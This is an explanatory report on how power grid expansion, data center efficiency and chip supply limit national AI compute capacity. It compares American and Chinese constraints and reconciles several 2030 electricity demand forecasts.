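# How power grid expansion rates constrain forecasts of national AI compute capacity

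## How electricity converts into AI computing capacity

AI computing capacity, or compute, is the total processing power of the AI chips installed in a country, whoever owns or rents them. Companies use it to train AI models and run them for users. To add compute, a country needs chips, buildings to house them, electricity to run them, and money. Chips can cross an ocean in a day, but power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Countries differ widely in how fast they build them, so anyone who forecasts national capacity has to make an assumption about the grid.

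Analysts disagree about how tightly the grid limits AI capacity, partly because a gigawatt can refer to the capacity of power plants, the capacity of a grid connection or the power used by chips. Confusing these quantities can make an estimate wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses electricity or a plant produces it. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a plant running at 1 GW for an hour produces one gigawatt-hour. A thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Grid operators plan in gigawatts because supply has to match demand at every moment, while annual statistics are usually given in terawatt-hours.

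Dividing annual electricity use in gigawatt-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the average power draw in gigawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers will use 950 TWh, or 950,000 gigawatt-hours, in 2030, which is an average draw of about 108 GW. The IEA's figure for 2025, 485 TWh, comes to about 55 GW. These are averages over the year, but power plants and transmission lines have to meet demand in the hour when it is highest.

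Electricity supply is usually reported as nameplate capacity, the most power a plant can produce under ideal conditions. The manufacturer determines this figure, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation*. Accredited capacity is the part of nameplate capacity that a grid operator counts on when supply is tightest. If the tightest hour falls on a winter evening, a solar farm without batteries, however large its nameplate capacity, has almost no accredited capacity.

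The reserve margin is the capacity a grid has above its expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. A grid with 115 GW of capacity and an expected peak of 100 GW has a margin of 15%. If 5 GW of data centers connect and nobody builds a plant, the margin falls to 9.5%. Some planners divide by installed capacity instead, which would make the original margin 13%. The Harvard Electricity Policy Group's glossary records this usage.

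Grid operators class a data center as a large load, a single user big enough to need its own grid study, often at tens of megawatts or more. It joins a connection queue, the list of power plants and large users waiting for the operator to study and approve their link to the grid. A firm connection entitles the user to full power at all times, while a non-firm one lets the operator cut the supply at agreed times. A developer can also build power plants at the site to supply the data center directly, which is called on-site or "behind the meter" generation.

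### From the grid connection to the chip

Less than half of the power that enters an AI data center reaches the AI chips. IT power is the power that the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, a site needs 1.4 GW in total for each gigawatt its computing equipment uses.

Some IT power also goes to equipment other than the AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, calculated these overheads for Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load. For every watt that goes to the GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips), the whole server uses 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and internal links. Management machines and the switches that connect servers multiply that by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical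 losses multiply it again by 1.4. The facility therefore uses 2.44 watts per watt of GPU power, so the GPUs get about 41% of the total.

Estimates of PUE vary, partly because they measure different things. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put the ratio at 1.145 for American sites serving AI equipment in 2024. That figure is based on energy use over a whole year, whereas Epoch AI's 1.4 is based on power at maximum load, the relevant measure for sizing a grid connection.

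Which of two sites counts as larger can depend on whether they are compared by IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946. The default peak PUE, the ratio of total facility power to IT power, is about 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for most others. At those ratios, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts in total and Colossus 2 about 1,320.

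The conversion from power to computing is then a single line:

> computing capacity = facility power ÷ PUE × computing capacity per watt of IT power

Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. This conversion uses only the chips' specifications for processing speed, but real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. By one measure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times.

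*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports a maximum draw of 8.5 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server, or about 1,060 watts per chip. A 1 GW facility with a PUE of 1.4 has 714 megawatts of IT power, so it could run about 670,000 H100s if it held nothing else. At a PUE of 1.2, it could run about 780,000.

The last term in the formula, computing per watt, changes more than PUE does. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts those figures into H100-equivalents. The estimates are about 100,000 for the 0.2 GW of late 2023 and about 1.7 million for the 1.9 GW of late 2025, so the number per gigawatt rose from 500,000 to roughly 900,000 in two years. They rely on published chip specifications and on assumptions about which chips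 OpenAI was using, though an estimate based on the company's cloud spending was broadly similar. Computing per watt also varies between chip makers, so a gigawatt may provide different amounts of computing in China and the United States.

### The world's starting point

Epoch AI estimates that powering all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW.

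No one measures AI computing capacity directly, so Epoch AI estimates it from chip sales, most of which the manufacturers do not disclose. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the methods, which vary by company. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides revenue by an estimated average price. For Google, it starts from what Google pays Broadcom, its partner in chip design, and for Amazon, from the size of known data centers. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts' counts.

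The next step is to multiply the number of chips of each type by the chip's thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most power it can draw for a sustained period. The chips alone come to over 10 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Multiplying by 2.5, close to the 2.44 derived above, accounts for servers, networking and cooling. Dividing 30 GW by 2.5 gives 12 GW of chips, and dividing it by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 21 GW of IT power.

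The estimate is rough. Most of the 90% confidence intervals on chip sales span a factor of about two, and the multiplier comes from a single server design, although the stock includes many. A bigger problem is that some of the chips sold had not yet been installed. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Scaling the 30 GW in proportion gives 24 GW or 18 GW. Both figures are probably a little low, because older chips need more power for the same computing. The 30 GW estimate is therefore better read as the power needed to run all the chips sold than as the power needed for those already running.

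### Why rated capacity exceeds average consumption

A constant load of 30 GW would use 263 TWh in a year. Actual consumption in 2025 must have been well below that, because many of the chips arrived during the year and servers seldom draw their rated power.

Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power draw as a weighted average of its working and idle power, with utilization as the weight. Utilization depends heavily on the job. Newkirk and colleagues report that servers in large training runs average 70–80% of their rated maximum power for months at a time. Operators install enough servers to handle users' requests at the busiest hour, so much of this equipment is idle for the rest of the day. The Berkeley model puts these user-facing servers at 20% utilization by 2030, compared with 80% for training servers, and sets idle power at 20% of the rating. If a working server draws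 75% of its rating, a training server averages 64% of rated power and a user-facing server averages 31%.

There are few measurements of idle power in commercial AI data centers. Industry experts told the Berkeley team that it could reach half of rated power, while a hardware architect at a chip company confirmed the 20% figure. When the team raised both idle power and user-facing utilization to 30%, its projection of American data center electricity consumption in 2030 rose by about a fifth, even though the installed equipment was unchanged. A forecast in terawatt-hours is therefore not enough to determine how many gigawatts of chips a country has.

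Data centers also request larger grid connections than they expect to use, to leave room for redundancy and maintenance. The Berkeley team puts average use at around 50% of connection capacity, but warns that this figure is poorly documented. Its central projection for the United States in 2030 is 649 TWh, an average draw of 74 GW, which corresponds to 148 GW of connection capacity. The new generating capacity needed to serve that load may differ from both figures.

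### How fast the power requirement grows

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Power demand grows more slowly than computing capacity because chips become more energy-efficient. The usual estimate of that improvement, 40% a year, comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 shows that the power newly sold chips need grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, doubling roughly every 14 months.

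This growth rate applies to annual sales of new chips. How fast the installed stock grows also depends on how much of it is recent. If chips sold in 2025 accounted for 10 GW of the 30 GW, then selling 1.8 times as much the next year would add 18 GW and bring the stock to 48 GW, a growth factor of 1.6. If they accounted for 15 GW, the next year would add 27 GW and the factor would be 1.9. The growth rates of sales and stock converge only if sales keep growing at the same rate for several years.

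The estimate that power for new chips grows 1.8 times a year may be somewhat low. The 40% efficiency gain describes the most efficient chips available, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, and the chips companies install can lag behind on average. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that, for the leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6 times a year. Total performance therefore grew about 2.5 times a year, while power needs grew 2.0 times, which implies an efficiency gain closer to 25% than 40%. OpenAI's capacity, as converted by Epoch AI, implies a gain of about a third. With these lower gains, power for new chips would grow between 1.9 and 2.0 times a year.

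### The smallest input sets the total

Whether a power requirement that nearly doubles every year becomes a bottleneck depends on the other inputs. A simple model treats a country's AI computing capacity as the smallest of the amounts that its chips, power, finished buildings and money would each allow. Each amount is in H100-equivalents, and the formula above gives the one for power. If a country has chips for 5 million, power for 6 million, buildings for 4 million and money for 8 million, its capacity is 4 million. Buildings are the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the total, so doubling the power supply would not increase capacity.

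Growth rates alone are not enough to tell whether chips or power limits a country's AI compute. Data centers' power use can multiply year after year without power being the limit, if chip supply is growing and utilities have enough spare capacity. The limit can also change over time. Suppose a country has chips equivalent to 3 million H100s, growing 2.5-fold a year, and enough power to run 10 million, growing 20% a year. Chips are the limit at first, even though their supply grows much faster, but power becomes the limit after about 20 months.

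Several inputs are scarce at once. The IEA describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital. It expects high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027. An analyst firm told the Berkeley team that the market is currently constrained by the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon that manufacturers assemble into chips. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* predicted that power would be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing.

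The four limits affect one another, which the model ignores. Money can buy gas turbines or space in a building that already has power, and more efficient chips provide more computing capacity from the same power supply. Chips can also be traded across borders where export rules permit, while electricity mostly has to come from the local grid. During a worldwide chip shortage, a country that cannot power its share of chips may therefore lose them to one that can. Power then determines where computing capacity is located, even though the chip supply limits the worldwide total.

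## Four views on whether electricity limits national AI capacity

If a country's AI computing capacity is limited by its scarcest input, the dispute about electricity is over which input is scarcest in each country and how easily money or better rules could change that. Four positions cover most of the debate. Their proponents often start from the same facts, and some of the positions are compatible.

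### Electricity is the binding constraint on the United States

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, set out this position in March 2025. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* names chips, data and electricity as the three inputs to AI and calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. The argument has four premises:

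1. Data centers will need far more electricity by 2030. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centers, counts over 80 GW of American data center capacity in development that could open by then.
2. The grid has no spare capacity to serve them. Nameplate capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but accredited capacity has stagnated and may even have fallen.
3. New supply takes years to arrive. Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, wait up to seven years for power, and a developer who ordered gas turbines in early 2025 would be unlikely to have a working plant before 2030.
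4. Chips are easier to get than power. The largest cloud companies cannot find enough electricity for the chips they already have.

It follows that the United States can add computing capacity only as fast as it can get power to new sites.

CSIS's demand figure is somewhat high. It expects the 80 GW to use over 800 TWh a year, although 80 GW running continuously would use only 701 TWh. The two numbers are consistent if the 80 GW counts only IT power, but then the equipment would have to run near its rated power all year.

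The claim about accredited capacity comes from a rough calculation by CSIS, which took the percentages that PJM, the largest American grid operator, credits to each kind of plant and applied them to the whole country: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. At those rates, replacing 1 GW of retired coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS acknowledges that other regions use different percentages, so the national total could be well off. The direction is harder to dispute, since wind and solar have replaced much of the coal.

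The claim about unpowered chips matters most because if companies could plug in every chip they bought, power would raise their costs and slow them down but would not determine total compute capacity. CSIS's main evidence is that developers prioritize "speed-to-power", the time a site waits for electricity, over price or land. In Memphis, the AI company xAI rented mobile gas generators instead of waiting for the grid, although large grid-connected plants produce power far more cheaply.

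Heads of AI companies describe the same shortage in several remarks that Chris Gillett collects in Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, which it called a significant challenge but one the country has the means to meet.

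These companies know their own shortages, but they also stand to gain from talking about them. Huang sells chips, and a customer who is short of power has good reason to buy those that do the most computing per watt, which are usually the newest. The others buy power and benefit if governments speed up its supply. Altman has also invested in nuclear energy companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that Goldman Sachs, which sells research and financing to investors and builders, has also warned that the American grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck.

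People who compare the American and Chinese grids make the further claim that China benefits. Roytburg (2025) interviewed David Fishman, who has tracked China's electricity sector for years, in *AI experts return from China stunned*. By his account, China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80–100%, while American regional grids typically have about 15%. The Chinese state pays for power infrastructure before the demand arrives and accepts that some projects will fail. American investors usually want their money back within three to five years, but a power project can take a decade to build and pay off. China can therefore use data centers to "soak up oversupply", and if their demand outgrows its new renewables, it can turn to idle coal plants. Fishman concludes that the United States cannot currently compete on energy infrastructure and that the gap will widen.

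The two reserve margins are probably not comparable. China's margin of 80–100% is most likely based on nameplate capacity, whereas American planners usually count accredited capacity. The gap would shrink if both were measured the same way, but it would probably not disappear, because China has idle coal plants.

### Power is a cost and a delay that rich buyers can overcome

Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain took the opposing view in their December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Its subtitle, as listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, describes power as "less of a bottleneck than you think". The essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which carries its authors' opinions and not necessarily the organization's. Their view does not necessarily contradict the 2024 forecast in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through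 2030*, because power could be the first input to run out and still last for years.

In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) makes the economic case that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for chips can probably pay for power.

Waiting for electricity can cost an AI data center more than paying a high price for it. Works in Progress puts the cost of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, a flagship project of OpenAI and its partners, at well over $40 billion and its peak draw at 1.2 GW. Over an assumed life of five years, $40 billion is $8 billion a year. Running the site at full power would cost about $1.7 billion a year at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American household rate. Doubling that price would raise the combined yearly cost of the campus and its electricity by about 17%, while leaving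 the finished campus without electricity would waste $8 billion a year. A gas plant big enough to run the campus would cost about $3 billion to build, at the essay's figure of $2,500 per kilowatt. Leaving fuel aside, the plant would pay for itself if it got the campus running five months sooner.

Companies can pay for several ways to work around a slow grid. Ostrovsky lists gas turbines, solar farms with batteries, and data centers that partly shut down when the grid is under strain. If one site cannot get enough power for a training run, a company could link several sites by fiber-optic cable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, likewise considers on-site generation the most viable option in the near term. The same reasoning can apply to governments. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* concludes that a national project could power a very large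 centralized training run without electricity becoming a bottleneck compared to chips "for a while".

Ostrovsky concludes that the United States will "probably" keep up, even if its AI data centers need 100 GW by the end of the decade. For comparison, all of American industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025. He points out that inflation-adjusted electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, which suggests that generation stagnated because demand did. Flat prices are good evidence against a chronic shortage in the past, but weaker evidence about how fast supply can grow now, after two decades in which utilities had little reason to expand it.

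CSIS cites xAI's Memphis site as evidence that the company was so short of power that it paid a premium for generators, while Ostrovsky cites it as evidence that a company can bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Ostrovsky is right that a lack of grid power didn't stop the project. But 140 megawatts is about an eighth of what the Abilene site will draw, and the Memphis turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, so other companies may find the approach hard to copy at larger sites or near other cities.

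A more general problem with the argument from cost is that AI companies together may not be able to buy what any one of them could. When turbine manufacturers have sold out years ahead, a higher bid moves a turbine from one buyer to another, but the total supply does not grow until factories expand. AI companies still gain if the losing bidder is in another industry, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to expand. So the argument works for AI as a whole only if AI companies can outbid other users on a large scale, or if equipment makers increase production within a few years.

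Epoch AI sells research, not power or chips. Its customers have included OpenAI, which paid for one of its mathematics benchmarks.

### The electricity exists, but the rules for connecting to it get in the way

In Works in Progress, Gillett agrees with CSIS that power is holding back American data centers, but he denies that the country is short of energy. He argues that private developers, who build most American power plants, respond to prices. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. As midday power lost value, investors turned to batteries, which went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW. Gillett concludes that developers in a well-designed market can work out what to build, provided that they can connect it to the grid.

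In his account, the system fails at the connection stage. Grid operators study requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue. Regulators chose this approach in the early 2000s, when grids had spare capacity and the main worry was that utilities would favor their own plants. Developers now file speculative and duplicate requests, which slow the studies, and the longer wait prompts more such requests.

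Operators also plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on Texas's main grid went unused for half the time. Gillett would let developers bid for faster studies and would connect new sites early if they agree to stop drawing power from the grid at peak times. He writes that a data center cannot be large, connect quickly and have firm service all at once.

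Some of Gillett's own evidence looks like a shortage of generation. Texas's grid operator forecasts that it will be unable to meet demand in the summer of 2028, and in 2025 PJM could not buy enough future capacity to cover its projected needs. Gillett argues that much of the missing supply is waiting in the queue to connect to the grid. He estimates that PJM's 2025 capacity auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of its long-delayed renewable projects had connected. However, developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have filed since 2000, so the queue's size greatly overstates how many power plants will be built.

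New rules would not produce equipment either. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*, a newsletter essay that also favors flexible use of the grid, warns that transformers, transmission lines and gas turbines are scarce and will probably remain so for several years. Gillett makes a good case that the grid has plenty of unused energy outside peak hours. His case is weaker for data centers that require firm power, because they add to demand during peak hours, when the grid has no energy to spare.

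### Chips decide national shares, and power comes second

China hosts about 15% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers, compared with 75% for the United States, according to an Epoch AI study summarized in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If electricity determined national AI capacity, China should be far ahead. The gap is probably due to China's lack of advanced chips.

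In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) argue that China's problem is now making enough chips, more than designing them. In 2018, the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one. By July 2025, Nvidia's B200 was three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. But export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. At SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, fewer than half of the chips reportedly work, compared with 90% for a similar process at TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei's output in 2024 was a fraction of the number of Nvidia chips that entered China legally.

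Software is the other obstacle. Huawei released its programming tools for AI chips twelve years after Nvidia did, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Blablová and Rahman expect these problems to put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless export controls erode or China solves several hard technical problems in record time.

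They do not discuss electricity, so ranking it second is an inference, based on the fact that a country that cannot fill its existing data centers with chips gains no computing capacity from another power plant. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also compares the United States and China by their shares of the world's compute. It assumes that China pools most of its 15% share in a single project with 10%. The leading American project would still have 15–20%.

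Electricity supply does affect how much a chip shortage limits AI capacity. By the specifications Blablová and Rahman list, the Ascend 910C does about half as much 16-bit computing per watt as the B200. A country with plenty of spare electricity can tolerate that inefficiency, so Chinese chips are more useful on China's grid than they would be in Virginia, although the spare power doesn't increase the number of chips.

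Huang has said that China is "right behind us" in AI computing, a claim that Blablová and Rahman dispute. He also has a commercial interest in the claim. He was lobbying the American government at the time to let Nvidia sell chips in China, and he gains if officials decide that export controls are not working.

### Which views are compatible

CSIS's thesis about the United States and the chip-based account of China can both be true. Suppose the United States has chips equivalent to 20 million H100s but power for only 15 million, while China has chips equivalent to 3 million and power for 30 million. Electricity then limits computing capacity in the United States and chips limit it in China, and the United States has five times as much. New power plants could add up to 5 million H100-equivalents of capacity in the United States but none in China.

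In this example, China's faster building gives it no advantage yet. But if its chip supply grew 2.5-fold a year and American power did not grow at all, China would overtake the United States in about 21 months. Fishman's conclusion therefore depends on how long China's chip shortage lasts, as well as on its power plants.

CSIS and Gillett disagree less than they seem to. CSIS finds no spare capacity because it counts what is available in the hour when supply is tightest, while Gillett finds a great deal because he counts the rest of the year. A data center can use the capacity Gillett found if it can leave the grid for a few hours; otherwise it will need the new plants that CSIS calls for.

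The real conflict is between CSIS and Epoch AI's December 2025 essay, over the United States. If CSIS is right, chips should pile up without power or go abroad, and American computing capacity should grow more slowly than American companies' chip purchases. If the essay is right, capacity should keep pace with chip deliveries while companies pay more for power. Each could also be right about a different period. In *AI is going to run out of power* (2026), Horton, a former British energy official, starts from a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold increase would bring them to 500 GW by 2035, when they would use more electricity than all American customers buy today. Gas turbines and flexible contracts might meet the industry's needs until 2030 and still fall far short of that 2035 demand.

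### The questions that divide them

Five questions account for most of the disagreement:

1. How much of the projected demand is real? Developers' plans are a "useful, but noisy" signal, according to Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*. If they abandon many of their projects, the shortage that CSIS describes shrinks.
2. How fast can countries add supply that they can count on at peak times? Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*, from the German insurer, finds that planned American additions look sufficient on paper, but that data centers may absorb nearly half of them.
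3. How long does a grid connection take, and how much of the wait could new rules remove? Gillett's case is strongest if most of the delay is procedural, and weakest if it comes from building lines and substations.
4. Can on-site power and flexible use fill the gap? CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites research at Duke University that finds room for roughly 100 GW of flexible data centers on existing American grids. If operators could use even half of that, electricity would be much less likely to limit American capacity before 2030.
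5. Does surplus electricity attract chips? If chips go wherever there is power to run them, countries that build quickly will gain computing capacity. If export controls and domestic manufacturing decide where chips go, China could have a large electricity surplus for years and still lack the chips to use it.

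## Forecasts of data center demand and national AI capacity

Forecasts of how much electricity American data centers will use in 2030 differ by a factor of two or more, partly because forecasters treat the power supply differently. Some leave it out, some use it to estimate when each site will open, and some use it to limit the total. A forecast that leaves it out estimates how much electricity the chips would need without showing that this much will be available.

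### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasting method is to project past growth forward. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Together, these trends imply that computing per watt at the largest sites improves by about 43% a year, close to the usual estimate for leading chips.

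Small changes in the assumed doubling time greatly change forecasts for 2030. New Carlisle held the record in November 2026 with 1,037 MW. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach about 29 GW in November 2030. If it doubles every 13 months, the pace Epoch AI had earlier found for leading AI supercomputers, it will reach about 13 GW. In 2025, Epoch AI projected a 9 GW supercomputer in 2030 by extrapolating a yearly doubling.

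These calculations do not account for electricity supply. Past records reflect any power shortages that slowed builders at the time, but not limits that builders have yet to reach. Construction plans suggest a possible slowdown. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, while the ten-month trend would require about 3.6 GW by then. A company could still start a bigger site in time, since the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

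The record is also a weak guide to national capacity, which can grow through many medium-sized sites. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data center database have a combined facility power of 20.4 GW, and the largest accounts for about 6% of that.

### Adding up sites and machines

Other forecasters count what companies are building. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 individual facilities. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes infers a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. It reports that about 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In September 2026 its database covered about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, so forecasts that add up its sites have to account for many that are missing.

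These counts mostly treat power constraints as delays. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis pushed back its forecast for a Stargate campus that Oracle is developing in New Mexico, one of the largest planned sites in the country. The campus depends on on-site gas generation, which needs a new pipeline. In March 2026 the state refused the pipeline a route across its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis then moved the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029. Epoch AI's November ranking still has the campus finished in 2028, with 1,750 megawatts of IT power, so the two counts differ by at least a year.

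EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities, counts projects too but discounts those at an early stage. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) describes three scenarios for 2030:

- In the low scenario, developers finish most of the sites now under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. Data centers then use 9% of American electricity.
- In the medium scenario, they finish everything under construction, 75% of the advanced projects and 10% of the early ones, which brings the share to 13%.
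- In the high scenario, they finish everything under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of the early projects, for a share of 17%.

The completion rates combine the effects of all obstacles, including power, permits and money. EPRI does not calculate how many projects would fail for lack of electricity.

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab estimate demand from equipment shipments rather than from individual sites. They estimate how many servers and AI chips suppliers will ship, multiply by each type's average power draw, and add cooling. In the data they use, yearly shipments of AI chips rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. The model does not include power availability. They say that putting numbers on possible changes in grid power, supply chains and regulation would be speculation. If the grid cannot serve the chips, their projection overstates consumption,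 and the chips are installed later or elsewhere.

### Taking the tightest constraint

A third method forecasts national capacity using the smallest-input model, so electricity limits the forecast only where it is the scarcest input.

In the central path of the IEA's April 2026 projection, data center electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. This path allows for bottlenecks that make faster near-term growth less likely. *Powering the Digital Economy*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), lists memory and advanced chip packaging alongside turbines, transformers and grid links, so power equipment accounts for only some of the limits.

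The IEA expects growth in data center consumption to slow, most sharply at AI-focused sites. Total consumption grew 17% in 2025, but reaching 950 TWh in 2030 requires 14% a year. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. Kauf's slides show consumption at other data centers growing by 40% from 2025 to 2030, which implies that AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030. If they kept growing by 50% a year, they would reach about 1,300 TWh. The IEA sees a possible upside after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

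*Compute Forecast*, from the European scenario project Europe 2031, gives a much higher figure because it treats chipmaking as the tightest constraint. It projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. The limit comes from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The project expects about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their output went to AI, they could produce enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to use 390–430 GW. In the forecast, annual growth in AI capacity slows from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25 as this limit approaches.

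Europe 2031 forecasts 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide without limiting the total by electricity supply. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so 370 GW would use roughly 2,000–2,600 TWh a year. That is more than twice what the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030, and the one-year difference between the forecasts explains little of the gap. Either the IEA has overestimated the bottlenecks, or many of the chips in Europe 2031's forecast will lack power or buyers.

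### The American forecasts in one unit

SemiAnalysis's *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the US buildout will go from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". The 84 GW could be the additions in 2030 alone or the total since 2026. Only the yearly reading fits the rest of the forecast, although the similarity to the 80 GW by 2030 that CSIS took from SemiAnalysis in 2025 suggests a total. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the market for on-site generating equipment for data centers to exceed 50 GW a year by 2029, which is inconsistent with only 84 GW of additions over five years. A total of 84 GW would also mean that construction slows to about 16 GW a year after 2026, but they describe it as accelerating.

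If the two figures are yearly additions, with steady growth between them, developers would add about 236 GW from 2026 to 2030. Sites that open during 2030 would run for only part of that year, so this estimate counts half of their capacity. If the new sites draw 60–80% of capacity on average, they would use about 1,000–1,400 TWh in 2030.

| Forecast | Scope | Published figure | Electricity use in 2030 | Where power enters |
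|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | World, all data centers | 950 TWh | 950 TWh | One of several bottlenecks |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | United States, without cryptocurrency mining | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 649 TWh | Not modeled |
| EPRI, February 2026 | United States, with cryptocurrency mining | About 380–790 TWh | 380–790 TWh | Within the completion rates |
| Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 | United States, sites added from 2026 | 21 GW a year rising to 84 GW a year | About 1,000–1,400 TWh (converted) | A cap on grid supply, with on-site plants filling the gap |

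SemiAnalysis's new American sites would use more electricity than the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use. The projection by Smith and colleagues, the latest from an official American source, also conflicts with the IEA's, though less sharply. If data centers worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024, as the IEA's growth rate implies, and American ones used 192 TWh, the rest of the world used about 223 TWh. Subtracting the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues project for the United States in 2030 from the IEA's 950 TWh for the world leaves about 300 TWh for other countries. Their use would then grow only 5% a year while China, Europe and the Gulf states all plan large sites.

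SemiAnalysis and Berkeley Lab differ mostly in how many chips they expect American sites to install and how much power they expect each chip to draw. Smith and colleagues' projection corresponds to 17.4 GW of new connection capacity a year, compared with an average of 47 GW a year for SemiAnalysis. If the 19 million AI chips in the Berkeley data for 2030 used all of SemiAnalysis's 84 GW, each would need about 4.4 kilowatts of facility power, three times as much as an H100. Newer chips draw more than an H100, so the Berkeley model may understate power per chip as well as the number of chips.

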